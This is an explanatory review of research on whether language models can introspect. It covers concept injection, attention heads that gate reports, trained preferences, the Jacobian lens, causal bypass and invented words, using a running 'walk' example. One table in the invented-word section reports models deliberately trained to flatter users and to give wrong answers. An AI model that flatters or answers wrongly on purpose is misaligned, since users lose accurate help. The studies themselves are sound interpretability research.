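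Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that detecting something unusual can itself be introspection. They see no reason to treat anomaly detection as a rival explanation if an internal change causes the report through an internal route and the report doesn't simply put the change into words. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means, because Singh and colleagues also require a representation about the model's own state. Lindsey concedes that he did not directly demonstrate such a representation.

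An ordinary word habit is part of a model's normal state. If a model always leans toward "walk", a mechanism that reacts to irregularities would not pick up the leaning, however well it detected injections.

### The heads behind a report

Zou and colleagues also designed a test that is less affected by a general tendency to say yes. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to give that token's label or answer "none". They read the answer from the logits at the first position of the reply, so the model can't pick up clues from its own text, and no second model has to interpret the reply.

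They then looked for the attention heads responsible. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports a position at all. One or two router heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. To separate these roles, the researchers took a run without an injection and replaced the outputs of both groups. The gate heads' new outputs came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' came from a run with an injection at another. The last two columns of the table show how often the model then named each position.

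| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection | Named the router heads' position | Named the gate heads' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 38.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 37.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 40.1% | 4.9% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so all three models had some information about where the injection was. Neither random patterns of the same size nor placing the concept's word in the text without an injection produced this ability. The second result suggests that the models were not just looking for an odd word.

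The averages include some poor results, however. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3% of the trials without an injection. The researchers also tested only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the accuracy would be lower for concepts in general.

The study shows that a change in activations can affect the answer by an identifiable route, and that partly separate components determine whether a model reports a change and where it locates the change. Zou and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in earlier work by Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, in which some features of the network respond to an injection and suppress others that would otherwise produce the default answer of no. Neither mechanism shows that the network represents its own state as its own, since a head could find the most unusual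 of ten positions without any such representation.

Another result may help explain why models notice some internal states and not others. Concepts that the models located well changed the keys that the gate heads read only slightly more than poorly located concepts did, by a factor of 1.08 to 1.22. But the heads' queries matched the changes from well-located concepts better, by a factor of 1.20 to 1.80. So whether a model reports a state depends partly on whether the relevant heads can read it, not only on its strength. A strong leaning toward "walk" could go unreported for the same reason, although the study did not test leanings between words.

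### Raising a score without knowing what it measures

*In-Context Neurofeedback* tests whether models can control an internal state, not whether they can report it. Lindsey had found some such control. When he told Claude models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, their activations matched the pattern for "aquariums" more closely than when he told them not to think about aquariums. But his prompt named the concept, whereas the model in the neurofeedback experiment had to discover what to change.

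The researchers asked four open models from the Llama and Qwen families to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score. They did not tell the models that the score came from a classifier that read their activations and estimated, for example, how positive the sentence seemed to them. Higher positivity raised the score in some sessions and lowered it in others, and in a third group of sessions the scores were random. A model that could control this state should have become more positive in the first group than in the second.

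This was statistically significant in 45 of 120 settings, but the effects were always small and varied between models and datasets. On the sentiment data, at the middle layer, positivity rose over the session under all three kinds of score, including the random one.

Even the significant results may not reflect control. They were most common for sentiment, where 24 of 40 settings were significant, compared with 8 of 40 for whether a statement was true. A high score may act as praise and make the model's activations more positive. In sessions that rewarded positivity, once a sentence was above the midpoint, more positive activations would raise the score and bring more praise. In sessions that penalized positivity, they would lower the score and bring less praise. The two groups of sessions would then diverge even if the model had discovered nothing about its own states.

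The researchers point out that success would have been evidence of privileged access, but failure doesn't rule it out. The test bears only indirectly on "walk" anyway, because a model that can't find and adjust an unnamed state from 50 scores might still answer correctly when somebody names a word and asks whether the model meant it.

### Did it mean "walk"?

Suppose the model has written "When the rain stopped they began to walk" and the observer asks whether it meant to write "walk". It will presumably say yes, and the prefilling experiment gives some reason to think this answer could draw on what the network computed before the word. But the model can have meant "walk" only in a limited sense, because a random draw picked that word when "move" was also likely. If the draw had produced "move", the model could have said with as much justification that it meant "move".

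The model also could not distinguish a word it had sampled from the same word typed by someone else, since its stored states would be identical in both cases. At most, it can tell whether it was likely to write that word. This check would distinguish "walk" from "bread", which might have had a probability of one in 100,000, but would do little to distinguish "walk" from "move", since both were likely.

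Any reader of the sentence would also predict a yes. A more informative test would use contexts where the model's habit departs from ordinary usage. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model gives "walk" a probability of 40% for a robot on wheels crossing a warehouse, while a second model gives it 1%. The observer could prefill "walk" in both models' answers and ask each whether it meant the word. If the first model said yes and the second said no, their answers would reflect their different habits, and nobody would have injected a concept. The first model might still be rereading the sentence to work out what it would write, which wouldn't require it to consult its earlier states.

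Passing this test would show only that a model can recognize "walk" as its own word. Comparing a word with an earlier prediction doesn't reveal why the model chose "walk" over "move", and neither does self-prediction. None of these experiments asked a model to explain why it preferred one suitable word to another and then checked the explanation against a known cause.

Researchers could plant such a cause by concept injection instead of adding a passage to the conversation. They could, for example, inject the concept of tired legs into a story and confirm that this raised the odds of "walk" over "move". To show that the model's explanation depended on the cause, they would have to find that it mentioned tired legs more often than a second model given the same text, and more often than it did after an unrelated injection that raised the odds of "walk" by the same amount. They would have to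 stop the injection before asking the question, because otherwise it could put tired legs directly into the explanation, as injection seems to have put the right concepts into Qwen's guesses.

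## Why some learned preferences can be reported and others cannot

An injected concept lasts for part of one conversation, whereas a word habit is part of the model's weights. Researchers can imitate a habit more closely by training a model to have a preference they chose, and can then ask the model about it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*.

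### Choosing a condo for Macbeth

The researchers made up 100 shoppers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The shopper preferred the option with the higher score,

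U(x) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the rescaled value of attribute i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose, with invented figures and only two attributes, that Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. A condo with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 40 − 36 = 4. Another with values of 0.3 and 0.2 scores 24 − 8 = 16, so Macbeth takes the smaller one.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices per shopper, and the weights never appeared in the training data. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights they were using. These correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The answers correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

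Common sense can't explain these correlations, because the weights were random. Macbeth was as likely to dislike large condos and high ceilings as to like them. But the models hadn't learned the weights perfectly, so common sense might still have influenced their choices, and a good guess could have matched that influence. Plunkett and colleagues therefore put the same questions to the original models, whose answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights. The trained models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, which were in other conversations. Simulating one choice internally wouldn't have been enough either, because a single choice provides little information about five weights.

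Training on correct reports for half the shoppers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people in such tasks is about 0.80. The models were also tested on 100 new shoppers, for whom they relied on their own ideas of what someone such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The training raised those correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because another model might have described the preferences just as well if common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

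Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model on Macbeth's choices might also have taught it to describe Macbeth correctly, without that description depending on whatever drives the model's own choices.

### Acting on a preference before reporting it

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family so they could look inside the networks. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a model's layers, and left the original weights unchanged. They trained the models only on choices, but tested both choices and reports during training. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B at two points in training.

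| Training step | Correlation of choices with intended weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1000, the model could choose a washing machine for Gregor Samsa quite well but could report little about which attributes mattered. By step 3000 its reports were accurate, although its choices had improved only modestly. The early model clearly had a preference that governed its behaviour but that it failed to report. The experiment also resembles word choice in form, because the model answered with a single token, "A" or "B", and the researchers inferred its preferences from the probabilities of those two tokens.

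The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report their preferences. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. If such a correlation is stable, an observer who knows about it can still learn something about the choices by reversing the reports. Of the Gemma-4 models they tested, again only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, learned to report its preferences well. But in each Gemma run, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, so the delay may be peculiar to Qwen.

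The early failure also depended on the models having to answer without writing out any reasoning. When Atkinson and colleagues allowed Qwen3-32B to reason first, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. Perhaps it considered some choices in its reasoning and inferred its weights from them, much as an observer would. The researchers checked this in only one training run, but it suggests that the inability to report a preference may be limited to immediate answers.

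### Early and late layers

To find where the preference was stored, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive layers of the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. These removals affected the model's choices and reports five or six layers earlier at step 3000 than at step 1000. The preference had apparently moved to earlier layers.

The researchers then compared 32 pairs of smaller adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new shopper's preferences from the same data, but one was attached to the model from step 1000 and the other to the model from step 3000. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well, but the step 1000 model reported badly and the step 3000 model reported accurately. They gradually scaled each adapter's effect from zero to full strength and estimated how much each part contributed to the change in the model's predictions. Contributions to reports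 peaked at layer 38 in both groups of models. Contributions to choices also peaked at layer 38 in the models that reported accurately, but at layer 49 in those that reported badly.

The proposed explanation is that the mechanisms that put a preference into words can only use information that reaches them early enough. Layer 49 can still change the answer from "B" to "A". But the network computes its layers in order, so anything computed at layer 49 can reach layer 38 only through the token the model writes, which contains the choice but not the weights behind it.

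Another experiment tested this explanation by restricting which layers could store the preference. Qwen3-14B hadn't learned to report its preferences when the researchers trained adapters on all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became much more accurate. The smaller number of trainable weights doesn't explain the improvement, because training only the later layers produced correlations near zero or below. This is the best evidence that location matters, since the researchers changed it directly. The experiment doesn't explain why the preference in Qwen3-32B moved forward on its own.

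Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign that the accurate reports were grounded, with the same cause as the choices. They listed the contributions of an adapter's parts to the choices in a vector a and their contributions to the reports in a vector b, and calculated

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

This measure equals 1 if the parts contribute to both tasks in the same proportions and 0 if there is no overall match. It averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In another test, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this recovered. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share. Neither measure requires reading the reports, so in principle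 both could work for reports in a format nobody understands.

However, all the faithful adapters were attached to the model from step 3000 and all the unfaithful ones to the model from step 1000, so anything else that changed in those 2,000 steps might contribute to the difference. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 100 shoppers within the model from step 1000, which reported some shoppers' preferences more accurately than others. There the correlation between the similarity and the accuracy of the reports was only 0.20 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). The similarities of faithful and unfaithful adapters also overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is false. Some adapters with low scores may be what the researchers call correct confabulators, whose reports are right but don't come from the cause of their choices.

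### Writing Spanish and calling it French

Other research started from what a model is ready to say and asked what else that information does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations h at one position would alter the activations in the final layer at that position and later ones. They averaged the results over positions and a thousand texts:

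J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one context. J-space is the researchers' name for the activation patterns that a small number of these words can account for.

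Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes experiments on Claude. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" before Claude answered. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude reported rugby. The planned last word of a rhyming couplet also appeared in the J-space, and replacing it changed the whole line. So a planned rhyme word such as "rabbit" seems to be a cause of word choice that a model could report.

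Anthropic estimates that the J-space makes up less than 10% of the network's activity and holds at most dozens of concepts at once. After the researchers removed the J-space's contents, Claude still wrote fluently, judged sentiment and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But it could barely do multi-step reasoning, and its rhyming poetry became worse than that of a much smaller model.

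One experiment tested something especially close to a word habit. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

Before the replacement, Claude would have named the language correctly and also written in it. The replacement shows that naming the language depended on a representation that writing in it didn't need. Similarly, a model could correctly say that it prefers concrete verbs, even though something other than the representation behind that report made it write "walk". Choosing an ordinary verb in fluent prose seems more like continuing in Spanish than like naming the language, so the cause of "walk" may well lie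 outside the J-space. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Anthropic describes patterns outside the J-space only as less reportable, so they may still be possible to report. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which would exclude something like "a weight of −40 for floor area". It selects patterns that make a model say particular words, so it is unsurprising that models can report them. The finding that the same patterns affect silent reasoning is more informative.

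These findings partly support the explanation that preferences in late layers are hard to report. The lens gives mostly noise in about the first third of the network, abstract concepts in the middle, and the imminent word in the final few layers. This fits the idea that a model can report a preference only if it is available in the middle layers. But layer 49 of 64 isn't among the final few, and the two studies used different models. Anthropic has released the code for the lens, so researchers could apply it to Qwen3-32B at steps 1000 and 3000 and check whether words for the preferred attributes appear only at step 3000.

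### Training models to explain themselves

Training might enable a model to report states that it otherwise can't. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the results of experiments on a network. In one task, the model described what kind of text activates a particular internal feature. In another, it predicted how an answer would change if researchers replaced some activations with those from a different sentence. In the third, it was given multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: A" and had to say whether and how the answer would change without the hint.

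The untrained Qwen3-8B was very bad at explaining itself. The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3-8B exactly matched the experimental result.

| Model giving the explanation | Replacing activations | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |

Qwen therefore explained Qwen better than Llama did after similar training. The results for features are less clear. A judging model gave Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own features an average score of 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen's descriptions of the same features. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and the instruct version of Llama 3.1 scored 77.1, neither reliably different from 76.2. On this measure, the advantage comes from being similar to the model described, rather than from being that model. This fits the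 objection raised earlier against Binder and colleagues, that a closely related model might predict a model's behavior as well as the model itself can.

The features task is also not quite introspection in the ordinary sense. Li and colleagues inserted a feature from the network into the prompt as if it were a word, and the model described that input. Training also changed the explaining model but not the model being explained, so the trained model described an earlier version of itself.

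In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024) considers what would happen if researchers instead wanted a model to explain its current self. The post discusses later work, so its date must be wrong. Each round of training might change the model's behaviour and outdate the existing explanations, so the researchers would have to keep producing new ones. Li also warns that many explanations are easy to guess. In "Paris is the capital of", anyone can tell that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the". A model that learned to explain "walk" from examples like this might only learn which words usually matter.

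### Reading a state or describing it from memory

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that training can produce accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B could accurately report how active a single neuron had been at a particular word, even in new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activation with a random value, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The model had apparently learned to estimate the activation from other information, which the researchers call causal bypass. For example, if a neuron responds to place names, a model can predict its activity from the word "Paris" without using the neuron's actual activation.

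To prevent it, they also replaced activations during training and taught the model to report the new values. Training minimized

L = w L(natural) + (1 − w) L(replaced) + β L(drift).

The first term penalizes wrong reports of natural activations, and the second penalizes wrong reports of replaced ones. The third discourages changes in the model's ordinary next-word predictions. With this training, the reports followed the replaced values much better and were generally at least as accurate for natural ones. The advantage was larger for unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, where the ways of guessing the model had learned from English worked less well.

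This method gave the model only narrow abilities. Training on some neurons or layers didn't help it report others, and late neurons remained the hardest to report, which Tang and colleagues regard as consistent with Atkinson and colleagues' findings. The training also seems to have created access that the model didn't have before. In one version of the ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers left the model's processing of the original text unchanged and trained only what came after. The reports then tracked replaced values no better than chance, even for early neurons. For neurons, the report was a number from an extra output component rather than a sentence, so it was more like a built-in measurement than a person noticing something.

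Plunkett's models could have bypassed their preferences in a similar way. Training on Macbeth's choices might have produced one representation of his dislike of large condos, used for both choosing and reporting. Or it might have produced a tendency to choose small condos and, separately, a stored description of Macbeth as someone who likes them. Either would give accurate reports. The overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found favours a shared representation in the faithful models, but they switched whole parts of the adapters on and off. It would be more convincing to change one preference inside the network, such as the weight for floor area, and check whether the choices and the reports shift together.

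### "Give me a lack answer"

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, and trained only the word's embedding. The training prompts ended with a request for the kind of answer the word stood for, and the sample answers were one sentence long. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant.

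When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms for the new word, one of them was "lack". The researchers saw little connection between "lack" and brevity, but when they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the 1.2 sentences in the training examples. "Lack" also shortened the median answer of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never received the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

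The comparison questions had no extra request, so part of the reduction might come from adding any odd request. But in a later test, Gemma offered "record" as a synonym for a word with the same training, and "record" didn't shorten the answers. The effect of "lack" therefore probably depends on the word itself. "Lack" was a useful self-report, even though it could be mistaken for nonsense.

Hewitt and colleagues trained other new words in the same way and tested Gemma's descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the new word. They asked Gemma for synonyms, and also asked it a dozen questions about what each word meant and had Gemini combine the answers into one instruction. The table shows how far each wording moved Gemma from its normal behaviour toward the behaviour in the training examples.

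| Trained behaviour | New word | Combined description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

The last row is the closest thing in these experiments to a favourite word. In the training examples, "like" made up 9% of all words, compared with 0.3% in Gemma's normal answers. The new word fully reproduced this habit, but Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The researchers had initialised the new word with the embedding of "single", so Gemma seems to have described the word's origin and missed what training had added. Even the 32% for the combined description may overstate what Gemma could report. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed how often "like" occurred in Gemma's answers, as any reader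 could.

No English adjective means "using 'like' a lot", so synonyms are a poor way to describe that habit. The longer questions allowed Gemma to describe the habit directly, but their results were still much worse than for flattery or wrong answers. Perhaps a model can describe a general kind of answer more easily than a preference for a particular word, but one habit in one small model isn't enough to establish that.

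A similar test could help with "walk". Suppose the model says it likes concrete verbs. The observer could tell an earlier version that doesn't have the habit to use concrete verbs, then check whether it uses "walk" as often as the later model does. If it doesn't, the explanation is at least incomplete. If it does, the explanation describes something that can produce the habit, but the habit may have another cause. "Lack" shortens Gemini's answers even though Gemini never learned the new word.

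All these experiments involved preferences that researchers had planted or states they could measure precisely. An ordinary word habit may have developed gradually from many sources and may not be stored in any single layer. A useful experiment would be to make one copy of an open model prefer "walk" by training only its early layers, do the same to another copy by training only its late layers, and ask both about the habit. The findings on Qwen suggest the first copy would give better reports, but they concern weights for attributes, not words.

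If the same pattern holds for words, a slight boost to "walk" near the end of the network would be hard to report. A representation of travellers as having bodies would be easier to report, because it would have to be available earlier to affect what the model writes about legs, stairs and tiredness. The habits a model can't explain might then mostly be ones that reflect little beyond the word choice itself. But this can't be a general rule, since Qwen3-32B at step 1000 was weighing five attributes of a washing machine and still could not say which ones mattered.
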